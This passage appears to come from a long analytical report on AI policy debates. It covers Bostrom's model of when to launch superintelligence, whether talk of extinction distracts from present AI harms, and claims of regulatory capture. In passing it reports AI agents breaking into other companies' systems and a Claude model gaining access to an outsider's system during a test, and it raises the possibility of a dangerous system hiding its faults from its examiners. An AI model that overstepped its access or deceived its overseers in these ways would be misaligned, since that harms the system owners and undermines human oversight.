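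At the model's death rate, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during a nine-year delay, but average life expectancy would still rise from 700 years to about 910. Someone who accepts a 50% risk and this rate of safety progress should therefore want a much longer slowdown than the year or two that Dario Amodei hopes to gain.

The model's results change greatly with the starting risk and how fast it falls. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, launching at once is best because the risk is already below the threshold. Launching at once is also best if the risk starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, because waiting reduces it too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. With no safety progress at all, an immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk. The optimal wait is longest when the risk is very high and progress is slow but real.

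### Two different death rates

The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times that rate. Bostrom uses both figures without reconciling them.

The difference comes from the simplifying assumption that the death rate never changes. For people to live another 40 years on average, a constant rate has to be 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. Both patterns can produce the same average, but the constant rate puts too many deaths in the next few years.

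This does not affect the 97% result, which uses only the averages, but it changes the waiting time a lot because the main harm of waiting is the number of people who die soon. Putting 0.8% into the formula instead of 2.5% lowers the threshold from 19% to about 7% and lengthens the wait from 9.5 years to about 20.

That overcorrects, since a constant rate of 0.8% would give people another 125 years on average. A more realistic version starts the rate just below 0.8% and raises it by 3.5% a year as today's population ages. People then have about 41 years left on average, close to Bostrom's figure, and the best time to launch is after about 15 years, when the risk has fallen to 11%. So in this example the simplification puts the best launch date five or six years too early.

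The assumed death rate also affects how much a short delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. At a risk of 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile in Bostrom's model if it lowers the risk by about 2.2 percentage points. At the real current death rate, 0.6 points would be enough.

### Credit for safety work

Accelerationists who use Bostrom's model against the AI safety movement also have to accept what it implies about safety research. The table below shows the model's results for a starting risk of 50% and different rates of progress in safety work. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formula.

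| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch | Best wait | Average life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | None | 700 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 910 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,230 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1,330 years |

If safety progress rises from zero to 10% a year, a long delay becomes worthwhile. If it rises from 10% to 50%, the average life lengthens by more than 300 years and the launch comes more than five years sooner. A movement that sped up safety research this much would help accelerationists by shortening the wait.

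Under the model, the movement therefore does net harm only if it delays AI after the risk has fallen below the threshold, or if the delay improves safety too little. A pause while the risk is high is beneficial if researchers use it well. The disagreement with accelerationists is therefore largely factual, and mainly concerns how dangerous AI is today and how quickly safety work is reducing the danger. Nobody has measured either of these in a form that can be used in the model.

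In a later version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but developers can run imperfect tests that very dangerous systems usually fail. They can then launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In all eight of his scenarios, this gives a better expected result than fixing the launch date in advance, and in four it also makes the average launch date earlier. The gains are small, at most 3.6% by his measure, but he assumes that the tests are infrequent and weak. Testing also helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

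Bostrom's view on when to pause gives accelerationists more support. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before wide release, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his scenarios, the risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months after AGI becomes possible. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if anyone could, and then pause for 16 months before releasing it widely.

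On that view, a slowdown now can be a mistake even if a later one would save many lives. But the argument assumes a rate at which safety improves after AGI arrives, and the real rate might be much lower, especially if a dangerous system can hide its faults from the people studying it. The plan also depends on someone pausing at the right moment. The leading companies are so close together that none could pause alone for 16 months and stay ahead. A pause that long would need an agreement or a law, and much of the movement's current work aims to make one possible. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would be a small pause of the kind Bostrom has in mind.

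The model also leaves out other ways to save people. Bostrom acknowledges that if doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a delay and the best launch date could move back by decades. Some readers complained that he varies the rate of safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Another reader suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that almost nobody signs up for it.

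### Discounting and diminishing returns

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the 3200s is worth as much as a year of life now, and many people would disagree. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then drops from 97% to 44%.

Discounting usually lengthens the best wait, because it shrinks the reward for a successful launch but leaves the danger of dying soon almost unchanged. The effect is greatest when safety work is slow. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's answer changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. With no safety progress, the answer becomes never to launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the wait grows only from 9.4 years to 11.3.

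Bostrom then considers that life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Diminishing returns lengthen the wait, because most people would value ten extra years more if they expected to live for 30 than if they expected to live for 1,390. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying immediately. When he includes a typical estimate of this caution from health economics, the wait rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

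The economist Charles Jones has studied similar trade-offs in which the reward is economic growth. As Bostrom summarises his work, a 2007 paper with Robert Hall starts from the fact that extra spending matters less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life keep their value. Rich societies therefore spend a growing share of their income on health. In a 2016 paper, Jones argued that the same reasoning can justify holding back growth, or steering inventors towards life-saving technologies. Safety is then a kind of luxury good, which people buy more of as they grow richer.

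Jones applied this to AI in a 2024 paper, "The A.I. Dilemma". He imagined a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. If a tenfold rise in income would make people only slightly better off, it isn't worth even a small risk of extinction. But the planner can accept much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

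Jones's result helps to explain why Bostrom's figures are so high. Bostrom weighs the risk of early death against the chance of a much longer life, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does. An accelerationist who mainly promises cheaper goods and faster growth has a weaker case than one who promises to cure ageing, and cannot use Bostrom's figures to support it.

### Future generations

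In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts future people, for later work that he says may never get done.

Bostrom had written about the impersonal view before. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" is about the opportunity cost of slow technological progress. He later summarized it as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they make an existential catastrophe less likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point more than a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

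The two views differ mostly on what is lost by waiting. On a person-affecting view, each person who dies before the launch loses their only chance of a very long life. On an impersonal view, their death is still a loss, but other people are born and humanity continues. On that view, the greater danger in waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation before the launch.

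Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls at the same rate as before. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with 0.1%, and ignoring any danger after a successful launch, gives a threshold of

0.001/(0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

A risk that starts at 50% takes about 39 years to fall that far, four times as long as in the person-affecting version. If other disasters were ten times more likely, the threshold would be 9% and the wait would be about 17 years.

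So the impersonal view does not always favour delay. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, similarly weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of launching. Bostrom also cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that humanity may be in a dangerous period in which it is advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but too poor to spend much on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the odds of long-run survival. An accelerationist who cares about future generations can use this argument, but it works only if the other dangers are large compared with the danger from AI.

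Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. The reader who rebuilt Bostrom's table tried a compromise, in which people alive today would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months if only existing people count. The compromise raises it to 11 years and still leaves them with an average of 1,008 years to live. Every case in the table then involves a delay of at least four years, although the sacrifice achieves nothing where safety work makes no progress.

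This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the model to argue for haste. People reach a very different answer if they care about their descendants enough to give up about a century of a thousand-year life, even if they don't believe that trillions of future lives outweigh their own.

Oliver Habryka made a broader objection to the person-affecting view. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on the slightest chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. He thinks that most people care about future generations, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily.

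Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive now, and often leave their debts to the next generation. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But Habryka had not claimed that people care equally about the present and the future, and a willingness to make even a modest sacrifice for the future is enough to lengthen the wait.

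### Consent and actual preferences

Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* is the angriest reply to Bostrom, whose work had strongly influenced him. Häggström accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives, but calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom's paper leaves future people out of its analysis. He also thinks the paper's caveats let Bostrom deny responsibility for reckless advice by saying he was only exploring one view.

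Replying to other readers who made similar charges, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might still deserve some weight in a more complicated view, and that philosophers have to study the parts of such a view one at a time. He also writes in the paper that it does not by itself support any particular policy. Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague had withheld some of its own ideas about language models, predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

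Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom mostly counts how long and how well people live, and pays little attention to what they want. He imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects most would refuse even 1%. Someone could reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström thinks risking all their lives on that basis would be extreme paternalism.

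He may be right about what people would say, though he offers no survey. Many people find the idea of living for a thousand years strange or unpleasant, but they might feel differently if a doctor offered them ten more healthy years, and then another ten. Bostrom mentions a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people making decisions for them had underestimated how much they wanted to live.

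Bostrom considers some of what people want for others. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have more years to lose, while younger people may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents. He guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only people who are alive, so it leaves out his own concern for later generations. When Kulveit raised the wish that the world should not end, Bostrom said it belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

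Häggström's third objection is about consent. A patient chooses whether to have heart surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone. Häggström asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a permanent ban. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

Kulveit had made a similar point about the surgery comparison, and Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision. He added that the actual decision process will probably not be the fairest or most legitimate one, so people may mainly want to know which way to push. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand, because a launch could raise everyone's life expectancy even though nobody had the right to impose it on them.

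The demand that companies seek the public's consent before launching superintelligence also creates a difficulty for people who want to slow AI down. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the very poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. A 75-year-old with cancer has not consented to a ten-year delay. Imposing a delay without consent differs somewhat from risking extinction without it, because people can end a delay if they change their minds, while extinction is permanent. Still, if a well-informed majority wanted companies to hurry, a movement that makes this demand would have to accept that answer.

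## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Accelerationists and their opponents mostly argue about lives that AI might save or end in the future. Other critics think this debate takes attention from people AI is hurting now, such as those wrongly arrested because face-recognition software misidentified them. This is often called the distraction argument.

"Attention" here can mean public concern, news coverage, donors' money or lawmakers' time, all of which are limited. Talk of extinction might use up one of these without affecting the others. There is good evidence that it does not make the public care less about present harms. The evidence on news coverage and donations is weaker, but most of it suggests that they are not diverted from present harms either. The critics' strongest argument is that talk of extinction takes up lawmakers' time.

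### The critics' case

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by the software that manages some workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They object to a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of industry leaders, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. In their view, AI companies justify such warnings with poor research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

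This argument depends largely on whether the risk of extinction is "imaginary". Hanna and Bender say that language models cannot reason, and compare them to a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy. If they were right, any time spent on extinction would be wasted. But their description is hard to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. The break-in also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones, because safety researchers had warned about something like it long before.

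Bender had already joined Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, and two other researchers in answering the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. They said the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing through exploited workers, stolen data, fake media and the concentration of power. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of the four, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The four still agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks on AI-generated media.

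Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres place the argument in a longer history. Their 2024 paper groups seven beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people, and the next three are smaller movements with similar hopes. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, says that Gebru and Torres trace these beliefs back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build AGI. They see hope of an AI utopia and fear of an AI apocalypse as closely related, and say that both divert resources and attention from more useful research on systems with a defined purpose, which people can properly test. According to a profile of Gebru in *Time*, the pair also think the beliefs lead people to tolerate poverty and inequality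 if this makes a good outcome from AI even slightly more likely.

Many people dispute the grouping of these philosophies under the label "TESCREAL". In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative and objects to treating such different philosophies as one movement. Oliver Habryka joked that he was apparently great friends with cosmists, though he had never met one.

The distraction argument doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. Even if all seven beliefs descend from eugenics, that would not show that anyone stopped working on biased software. If the beliefs have nothing in common, a parliament that spends time discussing extinction could still have too little left for present harms. The paper mainly attacks building AGI, so it counts against the AI safety movement mostly to the extent that the movement helped start the race to build it.

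Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. According to the argument, talk of extinction attracts investment, gives technology executives more influence, lets companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist, and these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Their explanation is incomplete, because the company that made ChatGPT was founded partly out of worry about AI.

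They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think cleaner data does nothing to prevent it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group is not entirely neutral.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

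In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in the writing would not affect people's answers.

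Participants then rated various harms and benefits. The February experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each one, or to be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. The table below shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. A negative number would suggest that they distracted people from those harms. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had none. It is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses (they registered 69 in advance), and some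 would look true by luck.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
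| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is statistically significant. If anything, a frightening story about AI seems to make people slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

The exception is the May result for impact, which only just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, as the critics would predict. The larger June experiment did not repeat this result. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect in June could have been anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as May's is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but half of the May participants were British, and nobody repeated the test with British people.

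In June, people also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They thought the two kinds of harm would have about equal impact.

These experiments can't show what years of reading about extinction would do, because participants read five headlines once. The headlines were also extra reading, so nobody missed a story about bias to read one about extinction, as a newspaper reader might. And a participant can rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas legislatures and foundations must choose which hearings to hold and which applicants to fund. The results are therefore weak evidence about political agendas and budgets. Hoes qualifies the conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness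 to present problems.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of survey, which forced people to choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans were asked which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages were split evenly among six themes, which were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and chose the most and least persuasive of the four. Each message came up about three times per person on average, enough to show how strongly people preferred it as well as where it ranked.

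Jobs scored highest on average, children also scored near the top, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This suggests that extinction competes weakly for the public's concern, although the survey did not test distraction directly. People were also predicting their own behaviour, and three messages per theme is a small sample. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

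Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children, because the rules that might follow, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, could also protect people from larger dangers. If this worked, attention to present harms would also help prevent future ones, which is the reverse of what the critics fear. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such a campaign could achieve only something minor, like age limits on chatbots. People who have spent years on present harms might also resent newcomers who took up their cause mainly for the sake of another one.

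### Press coverage

It is harder to tell whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from what people search for online.

Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement on extinction appeared, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that the searches had started from a very low base. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November barely affected the number of searches. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose then, after staying near zero through all the earlier warnings about catastrophe. This present harm apparently did more to interest people in regulating AI than two years of talk about extinction.

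Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp than to its critics. Grunewald compared searches for existential risk with searches for 14 topics, people and organisations associated with less speculative harms, allowing for the general rise of interest in AI. He found no clear effect for ten of them. Searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose when existential risk was in the news. Searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell slightly, by 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations.

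The model relies on the unlikely assumption that nothing else affected both sets of searches, and Grunewald calls the result weak evidence. But critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. Perhaps journalists who reported the warnings wanted somebody to dispute them.

Present harms can get more coverage than before and still get less than they would have without talk of extinction. Suppose a newspaper used to run 10 stories about AI a month, 6 of them on present harms. After ChatGPT it runs 60, with 15 on present harms and 20 on extinction. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 60% to 25%. A critic will say the 20 extinction stories could have been about bias, while a defender will say the editor would have filled the space with product launches or with something other than AI. Counting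 articles can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the editor would have printed instead.

### Money

Foundations kept funding work on present harms after extinction became a popular subject. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the main extinction warnings, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they gave no timetable.

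Grunewald collected these figures too, and they rule out only a sudden collapse in funding. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided some of the 2023 awards before the warnings appeared. The recipients are also among the best-known groups in the field. The figures would not show a slower decline or one that hurt smaller groups.

AI safety now gets far more from Coefficient Giving alone than any of these grants provided. Whether this took money from work on bias depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise. Many of them are effective altruists, whose other main causes include global health, farm animals and pandemics. So AI safety has probably taken more money from malaria nets than from studies of biased hiring software. Someone could reasonably think this is worse, but Gebru and Bender make a different complaint.

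Gebru and Torres say that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL movements, and that this has motivated much of the spending on AGI. But people who invest in AI companies mostly hope to make a profit, and few of them would otherwise have given the money to DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

### Lawmakers' time

The distraction argument is most plausible for governments, because a committee that spends a day on one subject cannot spend it on another. Some governments have nevertheless taken up both agendas. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of very powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts resources and legislative attention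 away from existing ones, but she called the order quite comprehensive.

In 2024, California Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues count this against the distraction argument. Newsom made a version of the critics' point himself, saying that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked smaller ones that might be just as harmful. But the laws a governor signs are a poor measure of how lawmakers spend their time. The legislature spent months on SB 1047 before the veto, and some of that time might otherwise have gone to a bill about surveillance or hiring.

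The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 provides better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks were about matters related to catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable because climate summits likewise concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others.

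That defence works for a two-day meeting but less well for a permanent institution. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with limited staff had openly set aside one present harm in favour of dangers it considered graver.

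Even so, fear of extinction was probably not the main reason for the change. The government was presenting its AI policy as a matter of economic growth and national security, and the new name fitted that. The institute also set up a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child abuse, which are present harms. So it narrowed its work to security more than it shifted from present harms to future ones.

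When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its provisions on both bias and dangerous models. Advocates for addressing present harms and advocates for preventing extinction both lost to people who wanted companies to develop AI with fewer restrictions. This suggests that the two causes don't mainly compete with each other in American politics, since one should then have gained when the other lost.

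Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, seems to have changed his mind for roughly this reason. He has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument, and that he dropped it before Hoes and Gilardi published their results. He distinguishes the claim that individuals are distracted from the claim that the coalitions that influence policy are, and thinks events have supported neither. He says that since Biden's order, people working on safety and people working on ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

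Others think the question is still open for institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's findings weigh against distraction at the individual level but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Such a gap would be hard to find by counting laws, because it would consist of investigations that officials never opened and experts they never consulted.

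### What the argument needs

The distraction argument succeeds only if attention or money is limited, talk of catastrophe takes some of it from present harms, and the lost work was worth more than what replaced it. A committee has limited time and an institute has limited staff, but public concern about AI can grow. There is some evidence that talk of catastrophe displaced other subjects at the British summit, and much less evidence that it did so elsewhere.

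Whether the lost work was worth more depends on how large the risk of catastrophe is. Suppose a government official spends a year on catastrophic risk instead of biased hiring software, and the work on software would have spared 1,000 people an unfair rejection. If the official's year reduces the chance of everyone dying by one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average, since about eight billion people are alive. Most people would probably consider that a better use of the year. *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial against talking about AI doomsday. Its title comes from the similar idea that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

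But a year of safety work achieves nothing if the danger is imaginary, and it does harm if the work backfires, as Karnofsky thinks it easily could. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction, whereas an official can count the people a biased program rejects.

People who think the risk of extinction is negligible have little need for the distraction argument, because they would consider any public money spent on that risk wasted, whether or not it was diverted from work on bias. Those who think the risk is large may accept a fair amount of distraction to reduce it. The argument matters most to people in between, who think governments should spend some time on catastrophic risk, but less than they do now. To persuade them, a critic would have to show which inquiries or staff a particular agency gave up, and what it did with the time.

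## Do AI safety rules serve the largest companies?

People who think governments should spend time on catastrophic risk can still object to the resulting laws. The usual objection is regulatory capture, a term critics use for two opposite problems. Some say that safety rules are so demanding that only the largest AI companies can afford to follow them. Others say that those companies use their own safety work to avoid demanding rules.

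Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI. So far there is more reason to worry that these laws are weak than that they will crush small companies. They exempt small companies from most of the requirements, and the leading companies were already doing much of what the laws require.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

Many of the costs of obeying a law are about the same for large and small companies. Suppose a safety law costs each AI developer $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and auditors. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 1% of revenue. For a company with $10 million, it is half, and the company would probably have to close or sell itself to a larger rival. But if the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and gains a slight advantage.

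The exemption only partly solves the problem. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend only 0.01% of that on the same lawyers, tests and auditors, so the law would still favour it over a smaller competitor that had just grown past the limit.

Licences are a bigger obstacle, because an official can refuse one however much money a company has. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes a detailed case against them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote it in response to a white paper on "frontier" models, the most capable ones at any time. Many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI or Google. The white paper proposed, among other things, that developers should need permission before building a model as good as the best existing ones.

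Howard points out that a powerful model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer. Nobody can guarantee that all its users will behave well, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself private and offer the public a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The few people with full access can then study the model, alter it and use it to build better ones, while everyone else falls further behind. Competitors and criminals also have strong reasons to steal the model. Howard thinks the licensing board would be an obvious target for capture too, because it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

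Howard would prefer governments to regulate how people use AI, especially in risky areas such as medicine. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* explains this position with an analogy it admits is glib. If someone had just invented the hammer, a government could require every buyer to get a licence, or it could let anyone buy one and prosecute people who use it to hit others. The analogy works less well for a tool that can act by itself. Howard argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but Anthropic has since disclosed that a Claude model gained access to an outsider's system during a test. His worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on that argument and is harder to answer.

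In a 2024 article for the Wall Street Journal, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) claimed that the true purpose of AI regulation is to suppress open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and to deter new competitors. It recalled that Microsoft used to question the security of Linux, a free rival to Windows. The Department of Homeland Security had just set up an AI safety board with 22 members, none of them from a start-up. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but the board only gave advice, and a16z invests in the kind of company it wants the government to protect.

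Matthew Petti, writing in Reason, thinks that would-be regulators want to leave AI with "an unaccountable monopoly". He fears that banning uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of the tools to defend itself. One of his examples is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known safety researchers. In the happier one, the American government forces the AI companies to merge under presidential control. This suggests that some people in the movement would tolerate a great concentration of power. But the scenario is a story about a future emergency, and no state has passed a law requiring anything like that merger.

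Others on the right suspect Anthropic in particular. The American Conservative objects to the company's efforts to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. It argues that Anthropic could turn a small lead into a lasting one by keeping unrestricted models for itself while competitors cannot learn from them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Axios reports that he also called Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals regulatory capture.

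The waiting period in those proposals would first affect the leading company, often Anthropic itself, and give its rivals time to catch up. Sacks has a better case against the proposal to let the government block risky training, since officials who trusted Anthropic more than its competitors might use that power unevenly.

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it. This definition does not cover companies that prevent regulation altogether. In the surveys the paper cites, between 62% and 79% of people support AI regulation, but a popular law can still serve the companies it governs. Metcalf also criticises several proposed remedies.

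### Safety work as a substitute for law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) are more concerned about companies that prevent regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that companies can use technology to reduce the law's burden on them. File-sharing services, for example, tried to avoid copyright law through their design. Yew and Judge think AI companies also use technology to influence future laws.

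The critics' best example is evaluations. AI companies promise to add certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and they call the tests rigorous. But when legislators propose binding rules, the companies say the science of testing is too young. Amodei gave its "nascency" as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively or too early when he commented in 2024 on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed. OpenAI had called the science "nascent" in a government consultation the year before. Everyone then agrees to do more research, which makes the companies' promises look more scientific without making them binding.

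Both descriptions of the tests could be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's engineers but too unreliable for a court to use. Yew and Judge don't claim that safety techniques fail, or that companies are necessarily insincere about them. Their evidence is mostly letters, policies and company announcements, which show what companies argued but give little idea of how many legislators they persuaded.

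Some of the largest companies release open models and use them to argue for lighter rules. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models in SB 1047. These requests complicate a16z's account, in which large companies use safety rules to attack open models.

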